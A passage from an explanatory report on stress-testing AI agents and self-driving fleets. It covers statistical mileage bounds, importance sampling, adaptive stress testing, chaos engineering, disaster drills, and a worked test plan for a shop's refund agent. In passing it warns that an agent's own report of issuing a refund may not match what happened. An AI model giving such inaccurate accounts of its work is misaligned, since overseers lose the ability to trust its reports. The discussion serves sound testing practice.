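| that the rate is no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| what the rate is, to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| that the rate is lower, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

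The first row is the rule of three, with miles as trials. For the second, the relative error in a count of rare events is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the count. Getting it down to 0.2 takes (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths, and at the human rate 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. The third row gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference:

miles = car's rate × ((1.645 + 0.84) ÷ (human rate − car's rate))²

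The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so small improvements are very hard to prove. If the cars were 5 percent safer instead of 20 percent, proving it would take 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any at the time, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. That fleet would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Waymo now has about 3,000 cars, which could cover the same distances in five months and 17 years if they drove at that speed without stopping. Large fleets have therefore made some of these comparisons possible, but mostly by carrying passengers after companies had already decided to launch.

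Thomas (2016) added in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, on a mailing list for safety engineers, that besides covering enough miles, the cars must drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers. Driving 275 million miles on dry suburban streets would reveal very little about how the cars would handle icy highways.

### Crashing more often on purpose

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used importance sampling to reduce the number of tests. They trained simulated cars to drive like real people most of the time but, at selected moments, to make dangerous moves such as cutting in front of the car under test. They then weighted each crash by the probability of those moves in ordinary traffic divided by their probability in the test.

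A drive involves many moves, and its weight is the product of their ratios. If 20 moves in a row were each ten times as likely in the test as on the road, the weight would be 10⁻²⁰. The researchers kept the weights manageable by leaving most moves at their natural probability, which makes their ratio 1.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32 percent of these tests, about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the crash rate from these tests matched the rate in ordinary traffic. The researchers needed about 91,000 tests to estimate the rate to within 30 percent, compared with 190 million in ordinary traffic. Each of these tests covered 400 metres. For 25-kilometre trips, the reduction was proportionally smaller, from 1.7 million tests to 1,800.

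They then put a real car on two test tracks and fed its software the positions of virtual cars around it. Their estimates took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while ordinary testing would have needed more than 20 million on each to reach the same precision. The researchers had checked their weighted crash rate against a direct count in simulation, but they could not check the track results this way because no one could run that many tests with a real car.

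The researchers also tried a different way of training the simulated cars. Crashes became more and more frequent during training, but the resulting tests underestimated the true crash rate, so a test that causes more crashes is not necessarily better at measuring how often they happen.

"Unbiased" here means that the weighted estimate agrees, on average, with the researchers' model of ordinary traffic. That model included other vehicles and the shape of the road but not weather. Feng and colleagues suggest using data from real driving to add weather. Until someone does, the estimate does not account for rain, no matter how many tests it includes.

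### Searching for the likeliest failure

Engineers who want to fix a system may care less about its overall failure rate than about the most likely way it can fail. Adaptive stress testing searches for that most likely failure in a simulator. A search program controls the system's surroundings, such as the movements of a pedestrian. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that after each step, the simulator returns how likely that step was and whether a failure has occurred. The program learns by trial and error to reach a failure through steps that are as likely as possible.

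The program looks for the sequence of steps that ends in failure and has the highest product of step probabilities. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian in two cases. In the first, the pedestrian hesitates and a sensor misjudges the distance, each with a probability of 1 in 100. In the second, the pedestrian suddenly sprints backwards, which has a probability of 1 in a million. If the hesitation and the sensor error are independent, their combined probability is 1 in 10,000, so the search would select the first case. The engineers decide what counts as a failure, and *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) notes that they can include near misses as well as collisions.

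*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The search found several kinds of near mid-air collision, which the researchers reported to the developers. A comparison with TCAS, the older system, made them more confident that ACAS X would be significantly safer, and their results contributed to its certification.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to self-driving cars. A search based on deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by Monte Carlo tree search, an older technique, and it found them more efficiently. The older search had therefore missed the most likely failure. If a search finds no failure, the system may be safe or the search may be weak.

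Researchers are still developing both approaches. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses importance sampling to find failures and cites a 2025 method that generates failures with diffusion models, a type of AI best known for producing images.

The failure rate can be much higher than the probability of the most likely failure. Suppose the most likely failure has a probability of 1 in a million, and 10,000 other failures each have a probability of 1 in 10 million. The chance that one of the others occurs is about 1 in 1,000, which is 1,000 times the probability of the most likely one. Fixing only the most likely failure would barely change the failure rate.

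A team also can't estimate the failure rate by counting the failures that a search finds, because the search targets conditions where failures seem likely and doesn't give each test a usable weight. Ordinary profile-based testing instead aims to quickly detect the failures that would happen most often in use, according to the software researcher Antonia Bertolino.

A team can divide its testing budget between searching for failures and random testing. Suppose a search finds that an agent loses a customer's order if the payment service times out during a long session. The engineers can check their logs for how often timeouts occur during long sessions, make that combination a new stratum, and run a fixed number of random tests in it. They count those tests toward the failure rate but exclude the search runs that found the problem.

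### Stresses that interact

To catch failures that need two stresses at once, a team has to test combinations. With five stresses that are each either on or off, there are 32 possible combinations, and with ten there are 1,024. Combination testing reduces the work by making sure that every pair occurs somewhere, without running every full combination. For five stresses, six tests are enough:

| Test | Heavy traffic | Failing tool | Little memory | Long session | Slow network |
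|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | on | off | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | on | off | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | on | off | off |
| 5 | off | on | on | on | off |
| 6 | off | off | on | on | on |

For any two stresses, the table includes at least one test with both on, one with both off, and one with each on without the other. The same kind of design can cover every pair among ten stresses, still with six tests.

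The table includes only five of the ten possible sets of three conditions, so the tests would miss a failure that needs heavy traffic, a failing tool and a long session together. Covering all ten takes more tests, but engineers can add just the sets they have particular reason to fear, such as the high load, outage and retries that together cause a metastable failure.

One run of each test is rarely enough, because many failures happen only some of the time. If a pair of stresses causes a failure in 20 percent of runs and only one test includes that pair, the team needs 14 runs of that test for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure. Running every test in the table 14 times takes 84 runs, compared with 448 for all 32 combinations. When a test fails, the team still has to switch off one stress at a time to find the cause.

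Most requests in actual use meet none of these stresses, so the failure rate in such a table doesn't estimate the rate in use. To weight the results, the team needs the share of requests in which the stresses occur together. It should count these requests directly in the logs instead of multiplying the shares for each stress, since stresses often have a common cause.

### Conditions that nobody listed

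Importance sampling and stratified sampling are unbiased only if every condition in which the system can fail has some chance of being tested. If the test plan leaves one out, there are no results from it to weight, so the estimate implicitly sets its failure rate to zero.

How much this matters depends on where the tests come from. Suppose 0.5 percent of requests arrive in a condition nobody has noticed, such as just after a server restarts, and 40 percent of those requests fail. If the team draws its 7,950 "normal" tests at random from real requests and accurately reproduces their settings, about 40 tests will include the unnoticed condition and about 16 of those will fail. The estimate will be correct, and the failures may lead the engineers to the cause. If the team instead writes tests based on its own idea of a normal request, it will probably see none of these failures and underestimate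 the overall failure rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

Part of every test budget should therefore go to random draws from real use, even though most of those tests will be uneventful. These draws can still miss rare conditions, since one that makes up 0.01 percent of requests has a 45 percent chance of not appearing in 7,950 draws. Live drills can supply more cases of stresses that the team can name but rarely meets.

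The team can also estimate how much of real use its list leaves out. It draws real sessions at random, sorts them by condition and counts the conditions that appear exactly once. Dividing that count by the number of sessions gives the Good–Turing estimate of the share of use that falls in conditions the sample missed. If 30 conditions appear once each in 10,000 sessions, that share is about 0.3 percent. Even if the system always failed in the missed conditions, they would add at most about 0.3 percentage points to its failure rate.

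The formula can count only differences that the logs record, and only for the period they cover. Waymo's logs from earlier, smaller power cuts could not have included a blackout on the scale of San Francisco's, so someone would have had to imagine that condition and add it to the list.

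## Producing stress on purpose in running systems

Some emergencies are too rare to wait for, so engineers create them. They can raise the load until something breaks, hold a steady load for hours, cause faults in a live service, or rehearse a disaster with the people who would handle it.

### Raising the load until something breaks

In a load ramp, a tester starts with ordinary traffic, adds more in steps, and records how many requests succeed at each step. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, another chapter in Google's handbook on running large services, recommends adding load past the point where the service breaks. Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 1,500. A well-built service still answers about 1,000 and refuses the rest, while a fragile one crashes or answers very few.

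The tester then lowers the load to see whether the service recovers without help, and how far the load has to fall first. Google also suggests raising the load suddenly, because a gradual increase gives caches time to fill. For services that use caches or keep data from earlier requests, it advises checking that answers are still correct at high load, when subtle faults often appear.

Simulated requests may not strain a system in the same way as real ones, so Facebook tests with its own users' traffic. *Kraken* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that sends more and more live users to one data centre. According to a blog summary, also titled *Kraken* (2016), the program first raises the load in steps of about 15 percent and checks the results every five minutes. It tracks measures such as the 99th-percentile response time and the rate of server errors. The steps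 shrink to as little as 1 percent as any measure nears its limit, and the test stops when a measure reaches its limit.

Facebook's first tests stopped at about 70 percent of theoretical capacity. After engineers fixed the bottlenecks, later tests routinely exceeded 90 percent. The company has since run 80,000 such tests a day on individual services, according to @Scale's *Live Traffic Load-Testing*. These tests stop before users suffer, so they measure how much load a system can take but not how it behaves when overloaded. To study overload, engineers need a separate copy of the system or a very small part of the live one.

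### Running for hours at a steady load

Some faults appear after a long run rather than under heavy traffic. *The value of soak testing*, by Grafana, which makes monitoring and load-testing software, gives the example of a program that fails to release 50 megabytes of memory an hour. In a five-minute test, it would lose about 4 megabytes, which nobody would notice. With 2 gigabytes to spare, it would run out of memory after about 40 hours. Long runs can also reveal lost database connections, disks that fill up with log files, and response times that gradually increase.

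Grafana's *Soak testing* recommends running a system under average load for several hours or even days. A 24-hour run would end before the program in the example crashed, but a graph of its memory use would show a steady rise of 1.2 gigabytes. Testers should therefore log resource use throughout the run instead of waiting for a failure. Tests of an agent should also include sessions that sit idle and then resume, like those that exposed the Claude Code fault.

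### Breaking parts of a live service

Chaos engineering means injecting faults into a live system to check that it copes. *Chaos Engineering* (2017) describes Netflix's Chaos Monkey, which shuts down single servers, and Chaos Kong, which simulates the loss of a whole region of Amazon's data centres. *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (2020) lists the main principles, which are to predict what a fault will do, base it on real events, run experiments automatically and continuously, and keep side effects small.

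Basiri and colleagues explain how Netflix tests whether people can still watch videos when the service that remembers their place fails:

1. The program makes two small copies of the group of servers that calls this service. If the group has 180 servers, each copy gets two.
2. It picks 1 percent of active users at random and sends them to the first copy, where every call to the service returns an error.
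3. It sends another 1 percent to the second copy, where nothing is broken.
4. It counts successful video starts in both groups, and stops early if the first group does much worse.
5. It returns everyone to the normal servers, deletes the copies and compares the two groups statistically.

Viewing rises and falls all day, so without the control group, engineers could mistake an ordinary evening drop for the effect of the fault.

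Netflix also injects delays, some slightly shorter than the calling program's timeout and some slightly longer. In one experiment, a delay of about 900 milliseconds occupied all the workers that handled a certain kind of call, so the program served its fallback to everyone for a while. With a delay that long, Netflix's default of ten workers can handle only about 11 calls a second. The engineers fixed the problem by shortening the timeout.

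An injected fault can still differ from the real one. Netflix once made a service return errors and found that the rest of the system kept working. In a later incident, none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them, which the experiment had not imitated. Experiments can also miss faults that affect few users. If one brand of television accounts for 0.1 percent of viewing and stops working completely, total video starts fall by only 0.1 percent, which is too little to notice. Netflix could include more of those televisions in the experiment, but it has been reluctant to expose more of their owners to faults.

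### Rehearsing an emergency

Drills test people and procedures as well as machines. *Weathering the Unexpected* describes the simulated disasters that Google runs for several days every year. In one drill, an imaginary earthquake cut off Google's headquarters and a nearby data centre. Some teams had planned to move their services to their own workstations, but the drill had disconnected those too. Staff elsewhere were ready to take over urgent alerts, but the system for redirecting them was also down.

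During the first drill, only one person found the emergency plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found it, but the line could hold only 40. Testing the servers would not have revealed either problem.

Facebook rehearses the loss of a data centre several times a week by moving its traffic to others. Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues report in *Maelstrom* that the first of these tests took more than ten hours, with many interruptions. Later, engineers could move all user-facing traffic in less than 40 minutes. In a real failure, when damaged cables cut off over 85 percent of one data centre's network capacity, engineers moved most user traffic in about 17 minutes. The practice probably helped, but Facebook also improved its software over the same years, so the times don't show how much of the gain came from drills.

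A team that does well in drills may still handle real emergencies badly. Haney (2015), in *Failure Is Not an Option*, recalls that Google staff had weeks to prepare for a planned shutdown of a server room, yet five people still needed nine hours to switch the file servers to another site and test them. An unannounced failure would have allowed no such preparation, so Google runs some drills without notice and keeps key experts and managers out of them. Facebook tests whichever data centre has gone longest without a test, at both busy and quiet times. Haney adds that organisers should probably reconsider a drill's design if nothing goes wrong.

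Real disasters still surprise teams that run drills. After Hurricane Sandy, the leader of Google's drills told Network Computing that the storm had "corrected a lot of our assumptions". Engineers can compare each real incident with the most similar drill and change the drill accordingly. They can't do this for a kind of disaster that has never happened, so passing a drill for one is weaker evidence of readiness.

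### Keeping the tests from hurting users

Live tests can do real damage. Google's drills have caused accidental outages and, in some cases, lost revenue. Teams usually limit the risk by exposing only a small share of users, setting a rule for when to stop, and having a quick way to undo the change.

Netflix limits its simultaneous experiments to a combined 5 percent of the traffic in any region. If a fault stops every video for 1 percent of users for five minutes, the total viewing lost is the same as in a three-second outage for all users. The harm is small overall but not for the affected users, who generally don't know about the experiment.

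A stop rule works only if the data arrive quickly. Netflix's main monitoring data are often five minutes old, so its engineers built a separate count of video starts that updates every second. They also had to raise the error threshold substantially to prevent false alarms, because one faulty device that kept retrying could make a whole group look broken.

Google requires a plan for undoing each test and staffs a command centre with people who can carry it out. The steps for undoing a test also need testing. Facebook once moved a storage system's copying traffic out of a data centre without trouble, but when engineers turned it back on, data arrived at more than ten times the normal rate and crowded out other services. During a YouTube outage, Google engineers shed load to relieve the system but caused a cascading failure, in which one overloaded part brings down others.

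Engineers can avoid some harm by first testing a copy of the system. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a study of chaos engineering in practice, mentions simulators built for this purpose. But a copy's settings often differ from those of the live system, so tests on it may miss some faults. A small live test is a sensible next step only when the likely harm is minor and reversible, such as a missing film recommendation rather than a wrong bank transfer.

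Google also exempts services that it already knows would fail a drill, which spares users an outage, but it still records them as having failed.

### Agents and driverless fleets under stress

Testers can stress an agent service by running more conversations at once, then making several shared tools fail at the same moment for every agent. In most of the research benchmarks described earlier, by contrast, each call fails independently.

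Testers should count correct work, safe stops and harmful actions separately. Suppose that during an outage agent A completes 70 percent of its tasks and hands 30 percent to a person. Agent B completes 75 percent, hands over 20 percent and pays refunds to the wrong customers in 5 percent. A success rate alone would favour B. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time.

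Testers also need their own record of what happened. Suresh Babu and Agrawal distinguish failures that the system detects from silent ones, in which it returns a wrong result without reporting an error. If an agent reports that it has issued a refund, testers can't tell from that report alone whether the money moved.

For a robotaxi fleet, the equivalent test is a flood of simulated calls for help, using, for example, recorded scenes of dark traffic signals. In the earlier example, the company's 30 helpers could answer 60 requests a minute. The testers raise the rate from 20 to 100 a minute for five minutes, which leaves 200 requests waiting, then return it to 20. The queue should take another five minutes to clear. If it takes longer, the helpers are working more slowly under pressure or something else is delaying them.

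Separate staff should look after the real cars during the drill, and the simulated requests should stop if any real car waits more than, say, ten seconds. Later drills can add calls from emergency dispatchers, or cut the power to the helpers' office. The company can then put a few dozen cars in a closed car park and let them block one another, which recorded scenes can't reproduce.

### A worked plan for a customer-service agent

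Suppose an online shop has an agent that answers questions, changes delivery addresses and pays refunds. About five customers start a conversation each minute, rising to 15 in the busiest week of the year. Conversations last ten minutes on average, so there are usually 50 at once and 150 at the peak.

The team builds a copy of the service with imaginary customers, orders and money. A language model simulates the customers, using requests based on real ones. The test is open-loop, and the customers repeat themselves or give up as real ones do. Each episode lasts 30 minutes. In half the conditions, the order database and the payment service fail together for ten minutes, starting at a random time between minutes five and ten.

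| Condition | New conversations per minute | Episodes | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 | 20 | 3,000 |
| Busy | 15 | 20 | 9,000 |
| Normal, tools down | 5 | 20 | 3,000 |
| Busy, tools down | 15 | 60 | 27,000 |

The team also runs three load ramps, each raising the rate of new conversations by five a minute every ten minutes until it reaches 40 a minute. The three ramps use 5,400 conversations in total. One 24-hour run at the normal rate uses another 7,200 and includes customers who return after an hour's silence.

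For every conversation, the test software logs the scheduled and actual start times, each model and tool call with its duration and result, every retry, and the final state of the order and payment records. It also logs memory use, queue lengths, limits and software versions. A program then compares the records with what should have happened and classifies each conversation as correct, safely stopped, harmful or unfinished. A double refund counts as harmful even if the customer is happy.

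Before starting, the team writes down what the agent must achieve to pass:

- At least 95 percent of conversations end correctly in normal conditions, and 90 percent in busy ones.
- While the tools are down, at least 95 percent end correctly or stop safely.
- Within ten minutes of the tools' return, the share of correct conversations is back to its earlier level without human help.
- Memory use and response times show no lasting rise over the 24-hour run.
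- No episode includes a harmful action.

Conversations in the same outage are not independent, so the team counts each outage as one trial when it applies the rule of three. If the agent does no harm in 60 busy outages, the team can be 95 percent confident that it would do harm in fewer than 5 percent of similar outages. If the shop expects four such outages a year, that limit allows for harm in one outage every five years. Treating all 27,000 conversations as independent would give a limit of 0.011 percent per conversation, far lower than the data support. The rule is strict, because an agent that does harm in only 1 percent of busy outages would have a 45 percent chance of doing harm in at least one of those 60 and failing on them alone.

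Suresh Babu and Agrawal estimate cost by multiplying the numbers of model calls, tool calls, checks and recovery attempts by their unit costs and adding the results. At invented prices, a conversation might use 20 model calls at 0.8 cents each, ten tool calls at 0.1 cents each, one check at 2 cents and one recovery attempt at 1 cent, for a total of 20 cents. The 54,600 conversations would cost about $11,000. Two engineers working for three weeks at $4,000 a week each would add $24,000, bringing the total to about $35,000. Repeating the plan after an update would cost much less, because most of the engineers' work goes into building the copy.

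If the agent passes, the team can try a mild fault on real customers, such as switching off product recommendations for 1 percent of conversations and comparing them with another 1 percent. At five conversations a minute, each group would gain 72 conversations a day. Detecting a drop in correct conversations from 95 to 90 percent would require about 430 conversations in each group, which would take six days. Netflix can get an answer much sooner because 1 percent of its users is a very large group.

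### What to publish

The most useful result is a graph of outcomes against load. The shop's three ramps might give these invented figures:

| New conversations per minute | Correct | Safely stopped | Harmful | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| 15 | 93% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| 25 | 81% | 16% | 0% | 3% |
| 35 | 55% | 30% | 1% | 14% |

The average success rate over these four levels is about 81 percent, but that average depends on which levels the team chose to test. The full table lets a buyer look up the results for the load they expect. It also shows that harmful actions appear only at more than twice the shop's busiest rate, so turning customers away before that point would prevent those actions.

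The team should report the dates and hours of the tests, the limits on time, memory and simultaneous requests, the retry settings, and the versions of the model and harness. It should also list the conditions it didn't test and say whether each was left out because of cost, danger, rarity or oversight.

Discarded runs belong in the report too, sorted by condition and reason. Suppose the team drops 300 of the 9,000 busy conversations because the test software crashed, and 90 percent of the rest end correctly. The rate for all 9,000 could be from 87.0 to 90.3 percent, so the agent might have missed the 90 percent standard. People outside the team can't calculate that range if the report gives only the 90 percent figure.

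### What official guidance and law require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends much of this in the playbook for its AI Risk Management Framework. The playbook suggests testing AI systems under high load and beyond their known limits, recreating the conditions of past incidents and near misses, and using chaos engineering. It also suggests that developers practise responding to incidents, measure how long their response takes, and document the conditions in which the system has failed safely. These are suggestions, with no set load or pass mark. NIST is updating the framework.

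The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, but doesn't prescribe a load test or drill. The European Commission proposed postponing this duty, among others, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. The final amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duty now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk by their use and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, as reported in Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Omnibus Deal Creates Industrial Safety Gap*.

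The amendments also state that AI used only for convenience or for help unrelated to safety is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety. Article 15 would therefore probably not apply to the shop's agent. Cars fall under separate EU vehicle law, and Article 15 is not among the few articles of the Act that apply to them. Member states may still allow road tests of AI systems in cars to check them against the Act's requirements, under a plan agreed with the authorities.

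California's 2026 rules for driverless cars set two time limits, one for answering first responders and one for directing cars out of an emergency zone. A company could directly check whether it meets both limits by running a drill that simulates a surge.
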